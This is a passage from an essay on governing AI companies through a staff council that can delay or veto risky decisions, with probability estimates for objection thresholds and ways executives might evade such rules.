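The right number of objections depends on how often representatives recognise an abuse and how often they mistake a sound decision for one. In this illustrative example, each of the nine objects to a real abuse with probability 0.6 and to a sound decision with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A delay that needs three objections fails to catch an abuse only when none, one or two of them object:

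0.4⁹ + 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ + 36 × 0.6² × 0.4⁷ ≈ 0.025

It therefore catches 97.5% of abuses. The same method gives the other results:

| Objections needed | Abuses caught | Sound decisions blocked | Abuses caught if four members never object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% | 5.3% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 0.09% | 7.8% |

If the company made 200 sound decisions a year that fell under the agreement, a threshold of three objections would hold up about 11 of them. Leaders could probably live with 11 delays of two weeks, but not with 11 vetoes that could each last six months. A threshold of five would block a sound decision only about once every five or six years. The threshold can therefore be low for a delay but should be higher for a veto.

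A low threshold also makes it harder for management to disable the council by winning over some of its members. If four members never object, the other five can still raise the three objections needed for a delay, even if two of them disagree. A veto that needs five objections would require all five to object, so its success rate falls to 7.8%. Rules that prevent management from winning over members therefore matter more for a veto than for a delay.

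A delay can also make a later veto more accurate. If the nine learned enough in those two weeks to raise each one's chance of objecting to an abuse to 0.8, at least five would object 98% of the time. They would need access to the evidence during the delay, or they would know no more than before.

The objections would not be independent. The representatives would read the same briefing, talk to each other and perhaps own the same stock, so a well-disguised abuse would tend to fool all of them. Suppose half of all abuses are obvious and each member objects to those with probability 0.9, but to the well-disguised other half with probability only 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but requiring three objections now catches about 77% of abuses instead of 97.5%, and requiring five catches about 55%. A false rumour could also turn the whole council against a sound decision.

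The council could make its members' judgements more independent by having each write down an opinion before meeting and by giving different members different experts. Neither step would help if nobody told the council about the decision. If it heard of only one abuse in ten before the harm was done, a veto requiring three objections could catch at most 10% of abuses, however good the members' judgement.

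### How leaders could get around the rules

A chief executive could try to avoid a delay by renaming the decision, for example by calling a release a "limited preview" or a military contract a "research partnership". Some American hospitals similarly avoided reporting doctors' suspensions by keeping them short. The list of covered decisions should therefore describe what happens, such as outsiders gaining access to a model, whatever the company calls it. If three representatives thought a decision belonged on the list, the delay would begin, and the arbitrator would have, say, two days to settle the question. Leaders would have less to gain from renaming decisions, but staff could misuse the rule to hold up ordinary work for those two days.

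Moving the work elsewhere would be harder to prevent. A company could give the model to a subsidiary, a contractor or a joint venture that had no staff council. The agreement could cover every business the company controls and let the council delay any transfer of a model's weights to another organisation. But it would not bind a parent company that hadn't signed it. If Google DeepMind alone signed, Alphabet might be able to move a military project to another part of Google. Even a well-enforced right can't stop a competitor from taking the work, as Palantir did when Google gave up Project Maven.

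A chief executive could also ignore a delay and go ahead. Within days, a court might order the company to stop, and the agreement could make executives who ignored the delay forfeit stock. These measures could deter someone who cared about money or expected to remain in charge, but would be less likely to deter a leader who thought a powerful model would soon put the company beyond the reach of its rivals or the courts.

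For irreversible decisions, the company could build the delay into its computer systems. Releasing a model's weights or changing an internal model's standing instructions might require two digital keys, one held by management and the other by an outside evaluator. The evaluator would have to use its key unless the council had objected in time. The chief executive in the hypothetical case would then need engineers willing to break into the company's release system as well as write the secret instruction. Some might agree, but the attempt would need more people and leave more evidence. Those who refused could show the council which rule the chief executive had asked them to break.
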